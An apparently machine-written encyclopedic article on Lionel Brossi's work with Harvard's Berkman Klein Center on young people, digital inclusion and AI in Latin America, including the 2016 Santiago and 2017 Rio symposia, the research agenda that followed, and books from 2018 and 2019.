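# Lionel Brossi and the Berkman Klein Center on AI, Inclusion and the Global South

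## Brossi, the Berkman Klein Center and the Latin American youth network, 2014 to 2017

Lionel Brossi is a communication scholar at the University of Chile who studies how young people use digital technology and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). He has done much of this work with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at Harvard University, mainly through Youth and Media, its programme on young people. The collaboration dates back to at least 2014, when it focused on how children and teenagers in Latin America used the internet. It turned to AI after the Center became one of two institutions hosting a large fund on the ethics of AI in 2017 and began asking who was missing from the debate.

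The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania. In discussions of AI, the term refers not only to income but equally to how little say these countries have had in how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. Chile is a borderline case because the World Bank counts it as a high-income country. Inclusion means that under-represented groups have a fair share in the benefits of AI, in its design and in decisions about it.

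### The scholar and the Center

Brossi studied the humanities before he worked on technology. He graduated in journalism from the Universidad Austral de Chile in 2004, then took a master's degree in comparative literature at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, a master's in communication at the Austral, and a doctorate in comparative literature at Barcelona. According to his profile at Chile's national research agency (ANID), *Lionel Ricardo Brossi*, he has worked at the University of Chile since 2013 and has been a Faculty Associate at Harvard since 2016. He also directed graduate studies at the University of Chile's Institute of Communication and Image from 2016 to 2018. His publications include an analysis of the language of Chilean presidential speeches and a study of a campaign against standardised school tests.

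Digitally Connected's *Participants*, a list of people attending a 2016 meeting in Santiago, includes a short biography of Brossi that does not mention AI. He was then working on Zero Bullying, a Chilean programme, and he and his colleague Patricia Peña were directing a project on data visualisation for journalists. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he now runs an AI laboratory at the University of Chile.

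Harvard's Berkman Center became the Berkman Klein Center on 1 July 2016, after Michael Klein, a graduate of Harvard Law School, gave it $15 million. The Berkman Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2015-2016* (2024) describes the gift. The Center brings together lawyers, social scientists, programmers and activists. It runs a legal clinic in which Harvard students represent clients, keeps a public database of requests to remove material from the internet, and has tested for web censorship in 45 countries. It also puts a good deal of effort into getting people from different fields and countries to meet, which is the work most relevant to this section.

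Youth and Media does research, advocacy and development work on digital technology and people aged roughly 12 to 18. Sandra Cortesi, who has a degree in psychology, directed it in these years and worked closely with Urs Gasser, a law professor and the Center's executive director. Both appear at every stage of the Latin American work.

The Berkman Klein Center named Brossi as one of thirteen new Faculty Associates for the academic year 2016–2017 and listed him again the following year. Faculty Associates hold academic posts elsewhere, often abroad, and take part in the Center's community from their own institutions, while its fellows mostly work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Brossi had helped to organise a symposium with the Center's staff before he was named, so the appointment looks more like recognition of a working relationship than the start of one.

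The Center also belongs to the Network of Centers, a worldwide association of academic institutes that study the internet and society. A group of institutes founded it at a Harvard symposium in 2012, and by the summer of 2016 it had more than 70 members in 26 countries. Leadership rotates, with institutes in Berlin and Turin taking the first two terms and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) taking over for 2017–2018. Under the guiding principles attached to the Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers' *Roadmap 2017-18* (2017), members keep control of their own research, and the association can hold meetings and publish joint studies but does not lobby or take formal positions on policy.

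### From Harvard to Buenos Aires and Santiago

The Latin American meetings grew out of a partnership between Youth and Media and UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children. By 2014 the two had worked together for about five years on how children around the world used social media. That April they held a three-day symposium at Harvard and launched an open network, Digitally Connected. Its topics included unequal access, safety and privacy, digital skills and civic participation, with particular attention to voices from the Global South, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Digitally Connected* (2014). Anne Collier, who writes on children's online safety, called the gathering small but mighty in *Cross-cultural in so many ways* (2014) and put the share of participants from the Global South at 40%. Brossi was among the participants.

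The network soon had about 200 people at its core: academics, activists, officials, philanthropists, technology company staff and some young people. Conectados al Sur, "Connected to the South", became its branch for Latin America and the Caribbean. The Center, UNICEF and Argentina's Ministry of Justice and Human Rights hosted the branch's first symposium in Buenos Aires on 9 and 10 December 2014, which about 90 experts attended. They discussed unequal access to technology, ways of bringing it to vulnerable groups, and the tension between a child's right to privacy and freedom of expression, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Conectados al Sur* (2014). Brossi's recorded contribution was a blog post in Spanish, written beforehand, that linked the Harvard meeting to the one about to open in Argentina.

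Eighteen months later he was one of the hosts of the second symposium, which his institute at the University of Chile organised with UNICEF and the Center. It took place in a co-working space in Santiago on 12 and 13 May 2016. Digitally Connected lists him first in the institute's organising team, ahead of research director Andrea Valdivia, Peña, and research assistant Tomás Dodds. About 100 people came, most of them from Latin America and the Caribbean.

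The theme was narrower than in Buenos Aires. Organisers wanted to know how long-marginalised young people were using the internet and adapting it to their own ends, and how more of them could get online. They named rural youth, LGBTQ youth, ethnic and racial minorities, young people with disabilities, and girls and young women. Eddie Avila, one of the people who sent in a biography, had co-founded a project in El Alto, Bolivia, that trained indigenous students in digital media and led to the first blogs in Aymara. That is close to what the organisers meant by adaptation, because the students were putting their own language on the web.

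The Berkman Klein Center's *Conectados al Sur* (2016) sets out the questions under three headings. "Knowledge base" covered existing research on marginalised youth and the internet, the gaps in it, and why findings differed between countries. Under "applications", participants were to compare projects on the ground, looking at failures as well as successes. "Interface design" here meant the exchange between researchers and decision-makers. The questions there were how evidence could reach policy and how researchers could respond better to what governments, companies and civil society needed.

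Much of the programme used formats other than lectures. A speaker opened each of the first two themes with a short statement, discussants replied, and participants then held an interactive session and reported back. Speakers also gave five-minute talks with slides that changed automatically every 15 seconds. At each round table, about ten people worked through one problem with a moderator, and participants could propose the topics. A lunchtime conversation covered hate speech and young people's identities.

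Young people had also met in separate workshops, and the first morning included a panel on their outcomes, with Brossi as moderator. Digitally Connected lists speakers from a Chilean government arts programme, the Center and Brossi's own institute. None is listed as a workshop participant. This was a fairly indirect way to hear from young people at a meeting about youth voices, though the agenda is only a plan and others may have spoken on the day. Brossi was also scheduled to introduce the programme with Cortesi, run the interactive session on applications, and share the final discussion and closing remarks.

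The meeting's results are harder to establish. Digitally Connected's *Storify Coverage* gathers social media threads, a video, and press items, five of which predate the meeting, but it lists no report of findings.

In *Weaving Networks in Latin America*, Lombana, one of the participants, described a round table he had organised as a fellow of the Center. It brought together researchers, policymakers and officials who worked on technology in education. They knew of several networks in the region but agreed that these rarely worked well because Latin American institutions lacked a culture of collaboration. Some who had worked in both the public and private sectors said that competition for resources made organisations unwilling to share data or join projects. Others blamed bureaucracy in universities and ministries, as well as egos.

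The table proposed a new network whose values included openness and shared resources. Its first project would be an open repository of teaching materials in Spanish, for use in and out of school. Lombana promised to follow up with a blog and a mailing list. This account comes from the table's own organiser, gives only that table's view, and describes a plan rather than a finished product. The diagnosis is still useful because it suggests that an outside convenor such as Harvard or UNICEF might matter in the region, since either could bring together people who were otherwise competing for the same money.

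### How AI came onto the agenda

Neither the published aims of the Buenos Aires and Santiago meetings nor the Santiago agenda mentions AI. The shift to AI began in Cambridge in January 2017, when a group of American donors set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. The donors were the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. They chose the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as the fund's academic anchors. According to Harvard Law School, their stated purpose was to support research and education that would steer AI towards the public interest and involve social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders and policymakers as well as engineers. The research programme and the fund together became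 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million in grants, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. Gasser welcomed the donors' support for a wider global conversation that would bring voices from other parts of the world "to our open and collaborative effort". The phrase is generous, and it also shows that the effort was centred on two neighbouring American universities, which held most of the money and were inviting others in.

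The Initiative chose self-driving vehicles, criminal justice, and the quality of news and information as its first three areas. In each, it planned to examine global governance, inclusion, and how far people could get an intelligible explanation of what an automated system had done. On inclusion, the Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* (2024) warns that AI may reinforce existing biases, particularly against underserved or under-represented groups.

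That worry involves a more demanding idea of "inclusion" than the one at the Santiago meeting. In 2016 the main problem was that some young people were not online, or had access without the skills to benefit. AI has a version of the same problem. If a health ministry offered a voice assistant to answer questions about pregnancy, and its developers had trained it only on Spanish, a woman in the Bolivian highlands who speaks only Aymara would get no help from it.

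AI can also harm people who are already in its data. Imagine a court that predicts which defendants will reoffend using software trained on arrest records from a city where police patrol the poor districts most heavily. A young man from one of these districts gets a high risk score and waits for his trial in jail, partly because officers had often stopped him and his neighbours. Both he and the woman are hypothetical. Data in Aymara would help her, but more arrest records would not help him, because he lacks any influence over how the court uses the software, or whether it should. A definition of inclusion that covers only access or better data is therefore too narrow for AI.

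The Center gave the subject a project of its own on global governance and inclusion. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI: Global Governance and Inclusion*, the project team started from the premise that AI could improve education or help to fight epidemics, and could equally deepen old inequalities and create new ones. From its dealings with policymakers the team drew three questions:

- How can the gap in knowledge between the people who build AI and the people who make policy on it become smaller, given how complex the technology is?
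- What tools of governance are available for AI, including any that earlier global problems have produced?
- How can universities help to create a sound forum for debate on the global governance of AI?

These are sensible questions for a university centre that advises governments, but they are about policymakers and academics. None of them addresses what the woman in the highlands or the young man in jail would want. The project's response was to work with groups from several sectors in the hope of reaching "a more inclusive future". Whether those groups would include the people at risk depended on whom the Center could reach.

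The older networks were useful here, although the Center had applied them to AI in Asia before Latin America. Its annual report for 2016–2017 names the two regions as its regional priorities for the year. In Latin America the Center was still working with UNICEF on marginalised young people and the internet, while in Asia the Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong think tank that the Center had helped to set up, was already holding workshops on AI in Hong Kong, Seoul and Tokyo.

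Several things then drew in the Latin American side. Gasser and Cortesi, who had helped organise the Santiago symposium, are the two people the Center lists for its project on AI and inclusion. Both sides were also concerned with groups that technology tends to leave behind. And the Network of Centers, now led by a Brazilian institute, listed the ethics and governance of AI first among six possible research topics for 2017–2018, ahead of hate speech and encryption. ITS Rio and the Center then hosted the Network's symposium on AI and inclusion in Rio de Janeiro that November, with money from the new fund.

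The evidence from 2014 to 2016 indicates that the youth network's members were asking for access, safety, skills and better cooperation, not AI policy, and that the funding and the mandate for AI came from the United States. The network supplied working relationships and a habit of asking which young people were absent. Fieseler (2018), in *Conectados al Sur Symposium*, reported that when the network met again in Costa Rica in January 2018, AI had become one of three main topics, alongside digital citizenship and the digital economy. Christian Fieseler had joined the Center as a Faculty Associate in the same year as Brossi.

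## The 2017 Rio symposium on AI and inclusion

The Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion took place from 8 to 10 November 2017 at the Museum of Tomorrow, a science museum in Rio de Janeiro. ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center hosted it on behalf of the Network of Centers. According to ITS Rio's *Global Symposium*, it was funded by the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Open Society Foundations and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). More than 170 people from over 40 countries took part, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018), a set of session notes and research questions that the Center prepared for IDRC. The Center's *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All* gives a similar attendance but only "more than 20 nations". Data & Society's *Let's Avoid an Artificial Intelligentsia* describes the symposium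 as perhaps the most significant conversation on AI and inclusion up to then.

The session notes do not name Brossi, and no known participant list or account of his own places him in Rio. The documented link to his work is Ezequiel Passeron, who later produced a book with him. Passeron belonged to Faro Digital, an Argentine organisation concerned with young people and the internet. He told the opening session that Faro Digital had held AI workshops with young people in Chile and Argentina and would present the results in Costa Rica in January.

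The first afternoon had two keynote lectures and a panel on equality in the Global South. The second day had a panel on data and economic inclusion, followed by ten group discussions on subjects such as algorithms, law, health and education, and a session of case studies. Participants spent the last morning on plans for action. The programme published by HIIG (2017), an internet research institute in Berlin, also lists a closed session for members of the Network. The Center's notes are summaries and often omit the speaker's name, so readers can rarely tell how many people shared a view.

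### Inclusion or self-determination

Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave the first keynote. She treated exclusion largely as a set of faults that education and better engineering could reduce, and she proposed a "4D framework" for doing so:

- Develop knowledge of AI through education, so that more people can use and build it.
- Decipher models, which means finding rigorous ways to explain how they reach their results.
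- De-identify data, so that nobody can trace it to the people it describes.
- De-bias data and algorithms, and reduce human bias in how people collect and analyse data.

The next day, the group on algorithms rejected the last of these aims, saying that "un-biasing" a data set made no sense because bias always exists, in people as well as machines. Part of the disagreement was over the word "bias", which computer scientists tend to use for inaccuracy and social scientists use more broadly. For example, a court's risk scores could predict arrests accurately and still be unfair. By the third day the organisers were asking whether developers should state their unavoidable biases openly rather than try to remove them. Doing so would be more honest but would do little for someone the software had wrongly flagged.

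Kyung-Sin Park, a law professor at Korea University, was more hopeful about engineering. He argued that people could write fairness rules directly into a system, much as affirmative action corrects the results of an admissions process. Designers would then choose the outcome they want and would not need to search for neutral data. This approach does not settle who gets to choose, and the algorithms group got stuck on that question. The group also complained that discussions of fairness kept returning to the same few cases, with hardly any from the Global South.

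In the second keynote, Nishant Shah, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, objected to the "and" in "AI and inclusion". The word suggests that AI is a technical matter, that inclusion is a human one, and that the task is to bring them together. Shah argued that each shapes the other and that both have histories of excluding people. He gave the example of training upper-caste Indian women as midwives, which brought them into a profession but created a new form of exclusion when they refused to treat lower-caste women.

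He also described a program that generated T-shirt slogans. One of the shirts, on sale through Amazon, had a slogan that encouraged rape. No person had written the slogan, but people had built the program and failed to supervise it, so it is hard to blame either the humans or the machine alone.

Shah's own proposal, "inclusive intelligence", is less specific. He wanted people to treat inclusion as something they constantly negotiate, and to think about what is possible as well as what is probable. A system that learns from past data can estimate only what is probable. His point about prediction is good, but it gives a ministry little help in choosing software.

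Sasha Costanza-Chock, from MIT, gave the example of body scanners at American airports, which sort passengers as male or female and lead to unnecessary pat-downs for people whose bodies fit neither pattern. Developers could add intersex and gender-nonconforming people to the database, or the airports could train their staff better. An unnamed participant wondered whether "we shouldn't have the system at all".

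In their summary, the organisers presented self-determination as an alternative or an amendment to inclusion. Under self-determination, communities decide for themselves whether and how others use AI on them, and have a right to stay out of a system. The organisers wrote that the usual concept of inclusion makes under-represented communities do the work of "performing" inclusion. They wanted policymakers to let those communities drive both the discussion and the use of AI.

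The criticism is convincing where a system has power over people who never asked for it, as with risk scores in court. The group on law reached the related conclusion that a right to transparency or an explanation might not be enough for people to exercise control together.

But Florent Thouvenin, a legal scholar at the University of Zurich, pointed out that data sets are incomplete partly because some people avoid AI services to protect their privacy. If many of these people come from the same group, a system may work worse for that group. A right to withhold one's data is therefore much less useful without a right to avoid the system's decisions as well.

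### Exploitation, invisibility and Free Basics

Many people in the group on data and infrastructure felt stuck between letting foreign companies exploit their data in return for services, which they called digital colonialism, and remaining invisible in the data and going without those services.

Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society illustrated this with Free Basics, a Facebook app that gives people free access to selected internet services. Facebook had used India as a test bed for the app, but India rejected it as a form of digital colonialism. Prakash's example left the group with the question of whether it is better to be included and exploited or excluded and left alone.

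One recorded answer about the Free Basics app was that it was better to be "data colonized", because a person then at least has access and a part in the debate. The group on social inclusion argued the opposite, saying that the app turned people into sources of data without their consent, simply because of where they were born.

Both positions have merit. A farmer who cannot afford a data plan might reasonably accept a limited free service, such as one for weather forecasts, because he would otherwise have none. The stronger objection is that a foreign company decides what his options are.

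On the data panel, Bruno Magrani of Facebook said that aggregated and anonymised data had helped organisers decide where to send aid after the floods in Peru in March 2017. During the Zika epidemic, UNICEF had aimed its prevention campaign at women, but Facebook's data indicated that mostly men were discussing the disease in Brazil, which led to a better-targeted campaign. Stefanie Felsberger, from a research centre in Cairo, saw users' activity as unpaid labour. She said that Egyptians who tag their friends in photographs are doing work that the algorithm would otherwise have to do. Her point is compatible with Magrani's, because data can save lives in a flood even if the people it comes from have no share in the profits or in decisions about its use.

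Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation offered a partial solution: Mozilla's Common Voice project, a public collection of voice recordings for training speech recognition. The project could include languages that large companies ignore. A community could then have its language in AI tools without handing the recordings to a single company, although it would still need people and money to build tools with them.

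### Money, enthusiasm and regulation

Kathleen Siminyu, of the technology company Africa's Talking, said that African developers had plenty of ideas but too little capital. She knew of someone in Kenya who was working on software for Swahili, but only as a "pet project", because funding was scarce. Some participants disagreed and said cultural barriers mattered more than economic ones.

Siminyu's examples support both sides. She ran a group for women in machine learning and data science in Kenya, but men still outnumbered women in it. Many Kenyan girls attend schools that do not teach physics, which they need to study engineering, and adults steer them towards languages. A grant would help the Swahili developer right away. Money could also pay for physics teachers for the girls, but someone would still have to persuade their families and schools that physics is for girls.

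Participants were similarly split over what the public in the Global South already believed about AI. Carlos Affonso Souza of ITS Rio had opened the symposium by asking people to consider opportunities that the challenges tended to overshadow. Several participants from the Global South then said that their countries had the reverse problem and were stuck in an "AI excitement stage". In one tally, apparently for India, four articles were critical of AI and 220 were about its potential. The notes do not give the counting method, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Souza's worry applied more to academic conferences than to the Indian press.

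Costanza-Chock's warning about Palantir, an American data company, shows why excitement can be a problem. An aid agency might work with Palantir on a harmless project in a refugee camp and judge it a success. But Palantir's systems also helped to select people for killing in war zones, so the agency would be supporting that business too. On this view, a government or charity has to consider a supplier's other work as well as the project itself.

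On the last day, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and Chinmayi Arun of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi disagreed over whether internet governance was a good model for AI. Internet governance is the loose system in which governments, companies, engineers and campaigners jointly shape the internet's rules. Gillwald wanted robust regulation and thought the open internet lacked it. Arun found the existing arrangements a helpful model, though she wanted investment in the Global South to include its people and points of view as well as money.

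Arun's position was more qualified than this suggests. A month later, according to the Internet Governance Forum's captioned transcript, *IGF 2017* (2017), she said that the Global North had shaped the internet's architecture and that this explained many of the South's particular problems. She concluded that researchers from the South should be involved in AI early. Gillwald could have agreed and still asked what would force a company to listen to those researchers.

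### Young people and the Chilean search case

Participants in Rio often mentioned young people, mostly to say that others should consult them. According to the notes from the opening session, youth voices "remain underrepresented" in conversations about technology. After the first keynote, participants said that young people should take part in learning about, designing and discussing AI, because it would affect them most. Passeron's workshops are the only example in the notes of someone already discussing AI with a group of young people.

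The health group considered two cases about teenagers. One was a thought experiment about girls in rural Nepal who missed school. A system with only the reported data would probably conclude that the girls were often ill, when they were staying home during menstruation because of a taboo. A local teacher could correct the mistake at once, but only if the developers asked.

The other case came from Chile, where people who searched Google for ways to kill themselves used to find sites with instructions. Todo Mejora, a Chilean foundation that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ teenagers, raised the problem with Google. The company then changed its results so that the foundation's page, which offers help and counselling, came first for that search. The notes give no date for the change and no figures on how many people sought help afterwards, so its effect on suicides is unknown. It is one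 of the few cases from Rio in which a local organisation got a global company to change a working system.

A Brazilian group, Desabafo Social, had some success with public pressure instead. It made videos showing that a search for "family" on the image library Shutterstock returned only white families, and that users had to type "black family" to see black ones. Some companies changed their algorithms or their communications in response. In both countries, local people spotted a harm that the company had missed or ignored, but the company still decided whether to fix it, so this kind of inclusion was useful but fell well short of self-determination.

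Todo Mejora already had trained therapists available online around the clock and was considering chatbots to reach more teenagers. The health group saw the appeal, since one therapist can help only a limited number of people, but thought it too risky to replace humans completely with chatbots.

### The research matrix

The organisers collected research questions from the sessions and from written exercises and sorted them into a matrix. Its four columns are stages in the life of an AI system: design (its purpose, audience and data), development (building it), deployment (its spread and use) and evaluation (measuring its effects). The five rows are kinds of intervention. The table gives one shortened question from each row.

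| Kind of intervention | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining and framing | Design | Is AI's focus on optimisation at odds with the messiness of real life? |
| Bridge-building, including infrastructure | Development | How can young people be stakeholders in building AI? |
| Educating | Deployment | How can people in poorer countries with little English get an education in technology? |
| Policy-making | Evaluation | How can auditors keep checking algorithms when the data keeps changing? |
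| Tool-building | Development | How can search engines spread sound health information? |

The question about young people is classed as bridge-building because it is about connecting them with the people who make AI, and as development because it concerns how AI is made. If this placement were taken literally, young people would join after someone else had decided what the system was for. But the organisers warned readers not to treat the categories as fixed, and the sorting is loose in places. For example, a question about sharing the wealth from AI appears in two cells with slightly different wording.

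Questions about self-determination also appear in different parts of the matrix. One, under design, is how to include people who do not want to be included, which assumes that they should be. Another, under policy-making and deployment, is whether to start discussing a right to be excluded from a world controlled by AI. Someone planning research from the matrix could easily take up the first without noticing the second.

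The cell with the most questions was defining and framing at the design stage, which included questions such as what inclusion means and how AI's biases compare with those of humans. The organisers attributed this to the "academic bent" of the audience, because these topics call for theory. If they are right, the number of questions in the cell reflects who came to Rio more than what people in the Global South most need to know.

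They deserve credit for admitting this. In response, they called for new partnerships, a redistribution of funding, and research that leads to action. They noted that institutions in the Global North dominate even research on the Global South. They also listed perspectives that needed more attention, including those of people with physical disabilities, industry, China and India.

The admission does not go quite far enough, because a more varied set of professionals would still have included only professionals. The group on social inclusion came closer to the problem when it observed that taking part in such discussions is a privilege, and that the academics and charities who lead them may not be accountable to the people they discuss.

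### What happened afterwards

At the end of the symposium, participants proposed keeping the network going with a mailing list, regional leaders, local versions of the event and a map of who was missing. For research, they proposed an open collection of case studies, a shared reading list, a dictionary of AI terms and tools to test algorithms for bias. On policy, they suggested an ethical oath for developers and visits to United Nations agencies to present evidence. Earlier sessions had proposed independent audits, stronger data protection law and public stores of training data.

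The symposium's most visible result was a website, AIandInclusion.org, which the Center launched on 22 February 2018. Harvard Law School described it as a range of resources on preventing bias and bringing diverse voices into AI. In an email to members of the Network, Bottino, a project director at ITS Rio, presented the symposium as the site's centrepiece. The site partly provided the shared collection that participants had asked for, although the organisers had prepared a reading list before the meeting.

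The Berkman Klein Center also published a framework for data commons in June 2018, which is similar to the idea of public training data. The center's list of later work doesn't include a developers' oath, regional leaders or local symposia, so those proposals may have gone no further.

The organisers took their findings to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, in Geneva on 18 December 2017. Bottino (2017) estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* that 110 people attended. Gasser told them that participants in Rio had doubted whether individuals could be left to adapt to AI through retraining, and saw a need for governments to act. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion* (2017) also summarises his point that societies had to move quickly while they could still influence the technology. Cortesi said that major reports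 on AI rarely mentioned young people. She invited questions for the Center's next focus groups with them and asked for help designing educational activities with young people.

The audience was less satisfied with the framing. One participant from India argued that having young people from the Global South design products or join online markets would not produce a Global South perspective. She wanted local populations to decide for themselves how to use AI, for instance by planning their farming with climate data. Another participant, Parminder Singh, asked how anyone could discuss inclusion without mentioning regulation, since users had never had real control over the design of Facebook or Google. A panellist accepted that there were probably more questions to ask. A man who had run a workshop on AI two years earlier said the questions on the organisers' slide were exactly the same as his.

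A workshop in Bogotá took place on 24 October 2017, two weeks before the symposium, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Inclusion in Action*. It can be mistaken for a result of the symposium because the Center published its account of the workshop in March 2018 and mentioned Rio in it. The workshop launched a new internet research centre at Colombia's Universidad del Rosario and brought together 45 people, including indigenous and Afro-Colombian women whose travel the organisers had paid for.

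Most of the discussion was about inclusion in general after the 2016 peace deal. AI came up mainly in an exercise in which groups imagined Colombia in 2100. Magnolia Morales Zamora, a Kankuama woman from a national indigenous organisation, spoke there about her people's struggle for the right to autonomy. Indigenous Colombians were thus already arguing for self-determination, independently of AI, before the Rio symposium took up the subject.

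The Center's other route to influence was IDRC, which was preparing a research agenda on AI and development. The Center wrote its collection of notes and questions as material for that agenda. *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018), the resulting agenda, was published in April and proposed research in three areas: policy and regulation, inclusive and ethical applications, and infrastructure and skills. Smith thanked Gasser and the Center for their input (*Matthew Smith on Twitter*), which confirms that they contributed but not which ideas from Rio made it into the agenda.

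## Meetings, books and a research group on AI and Latin American youth, 2018 to 2019

Two months after the Rio symposium, the Conectados al Sur network met in San José, Costa Rica, on 15 and 16 January 2018. The University of Costa Rica's communication school hosted it with Brossi's institute at the University of Chile, Faro Digital, UNICEF and the Berkman Klein Center. Fieseler put attendance at almost 100, about the same as in Santiago in 2016. AI was now a separate theme, alongside digital citizenship and the digital economy.

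The organisers also set aside time for research methods that involve young people. These included co-design, in which researchers make a technology, policy or study with the people it will affect, and participatory research, in which those people help produce the evidence. The Center's summary mentions these methods but does not describe a session that used them. Hablatam, a study the network began soon afterwards, shows much more clearly how they worked.

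Before the symposium, the network ran workshops in five countries on what young people thought about the three themes. These probably included the ones in Chile and Argentina that Passeron had mentioned in Rio. The Center reported that the symposium drew on the workshops, but did not report what the young people said. *Youth and AI*, a set of slides by Cortesi from about 2019, mentions 213 participants aged 12 to 18 in Chile, Costa Rica, Uruguay and Paraguay. The slides do not name the event or give results, and the list of countries omits Argentina, so the figure may refer to something else.

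### From digital inclusion to AI

Brossi was one of eight editors of the network's next book, published in May 2018. *Jóvenes, transformación digital y formas de inclusión en América Latina* (Cobo, Cortesi and colleagues, 2018) collects work on young people, digital change and forms of inclusion. A research centre at Uruguay's Ceibal Foundation, which works on technology in education, published it with Penguin Random House in Montevideo. The editors found material through an open call that also accepted creative work. The Berkman Klein Center describes the book as a reflection on the challenges and opportunities of young people's digital practices. Neither the title nor that description mentions AI, so the book seems closer to the meetings of 2014 to 2016 than to the one in Rio.

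A year later, the Center's Youth and Media team published *Youth and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a 21-page briefing on AI and people aged 12 to 18. It covered education, health and the future of work, among other subjects. Alexa Hasse, Sandra Cortesi, Andrés Lombana-Bermúdez and Urs Gasser wrote it. Brossi was not an author, though the briefing is easy to mistake for part of his work because the Center lists it under Conectados al Sur.

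The briefing consists mostly of questions. One is how designers of mental health tools can allow for cultural differences in how young people express distress. In her slides, Cortesi presented this question alongside a World Health Organization estimate that 76% to 85% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries get no treatment. Software that detects suicide risk in people's writing could reach some of them. But if its developers trained it on American teenagers' writing, it might miss a Chilean girl who describes her despair as tiredness.

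The briefing also covers US privacy law, under which parents, or sometimes schools, usually consent to the use of a young person's data. Teenagers have little or no legal right to refuse. This complicates the idea of self-determination from Rio, because a community could gain control over its data while adults still made every decision.

### The 2019 book on AI and wellbeing

Brossi, Dodds and Passeron (2019) addressed AI directly in *Inteligencia artificial y bienestar de las juventudes en América Latina* ("Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of young people in Latin America"). Dodds had helped to organise the Santiago meeting. The book has 276 pages, 46 contributors and five parts, according to *Reseña*, a review by Palenzuela Fundora (2020) in the Chilean journal *Última Década*. She also worked with Brossi on Hablatam, so her criticisms deserve more weight than her praise.

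The first part explains what AI is and is not. Its editor, Sánchez, distinguished narrow AI, which does one task well, from general AI, which could have all the features of human intelligence. The review gives the robots of Boston Dynamics, an American company, as an example of general AI. The example is wrong, because those robots were very good at walking and keeping their balance but had nothing like the full range of human abilities.

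In the second part, on inclusion and exclusion, Brossi and Dodds argued that a discussion of users' political and cultural development should also consider the infrastructure those users depend on, most of which belongs to a few companies in the United States and China. This goes beyond the 2016 meeting's concern with access and use.

Four chapters show the range of the book:

- Rocha and Guío, drawing on their work in Colombia, wanted every AI policy and application to put children's rights first. They asked for binding rules on data protection as well as ethical principles, and for institutions to guarantee the "best interests" of the child.
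- Bonilla and Crovo, from Argentina, studied how young people search for information. They argued that those who do not know that algorithms select what they see cannot judge it critically and miss many opportunities. In their view, the digital world reproduces existing inequalities, partly for this reason.
- A Chilean case study of Instagram argued that the design of the app encourages users to present themselves in similar ways to get likes. Young people whose lives do not fit the pattern are left at a distance.
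- A Mexican chapter described an AI tutoring system in the online secondary school of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, which adapts lessons to each student and automates some teaching.

Rocha and Guío's proposal is the most useful for a government because they say who should have duties and why. One difficulty is that adults normally decide what a child's best interests are. A teenager might want to ask a chatbot about his sexuality without his parents finding out, while a regulator might think parents should see the conversation.

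The Instagram chapter raises a problem for the book's idea of wellbeing. According to Palenzuela Fundora, several contributors treated wellbeing partly as having opportunities for inclusion and not suffering online the inequalities that exist offline. She rightly thought the concept needed more work. A girl in Santiago with a new phone and a fast connection might spend her evenings comparing herself with other girls on Instagram. She would be included by most measures, but she might be miserable. If wellbeing mostly means inclusion, researchers cannot ask whether inclusion has made her life better.

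The part on education is more cautious than its Mexican example suggests. In their introduction to it, Lombana and Passeron noted that AI had been used in teaching since the 1990s, with some good results, but that the region was still far from seeing the promised benefits of technology, such as equal access to knowledge. Another chapter used Brazilian survey data to show that children's digital skills reflected social inequalities. A good tutoring system would therefore be most useful to students who already had a device and knew how to use it.

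Contributors to the fourth part objected that companies and governments often leave privacy to individual young people, expecting them to read and understand the privacy policy of every service they use. Companies write these policies for adults, who do not know much about the subject either. Brazilians wrote all five chapters in this part, and Palenzuela Fundora felt this unbalanced a book that had tried to show different countries. In a chapter on Netflix in the last part, which covers stories told across several media, Bron pointed out that the company combines its recommendation algorithms with experiments and observation of users, so AI alone does not explain its decisions.

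María José Ravalli of UNICEF and Cortesi wrote in the foreword that this was the first collective work on AI and young people's wellbeing with a focus on Latin America and voices from the region. The claim is plausible, since the 2018 book was not presented as a work on AI, and the Center's briefing came from Harvard and had no regional focus. But both came from the same circle, and a single earlier collection from elsewhere would refute it. The claim is also narrow, because an earlier book would count against it only by meeting several conditions at once. Palenzuela Fundora quotes the claim without comparing the book with others.

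Her main criticism is of how the book treats young people. Some contributors used "youth" only as a label for the people they studied or wanted to reach, and others explained behaviour by age. As a result, the book sometimes hid what young people could do and make online. She also wanted the contributors to be clearer about their politics and to challenge governments and the companies that own the algorithms more sharply. The first criticism matters more here because the network had been promising since 2014 to let young people speak for themselves.

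### Hablatam: asking young people

Brossi led the network's Hablatam project with Mauricio Olivera of Uruguay's University of the Republic. The team studied young people's digital skills, gaps in online content, and how young people find, check and share information. A content gap meant that something young people wanted or needed was missing, unavailable in their language, of poor quality or unrelated to their lives. Uruguay's research agency and the Ceibal Foundation funded work in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, and ITS Rio ran a Brazilian study.

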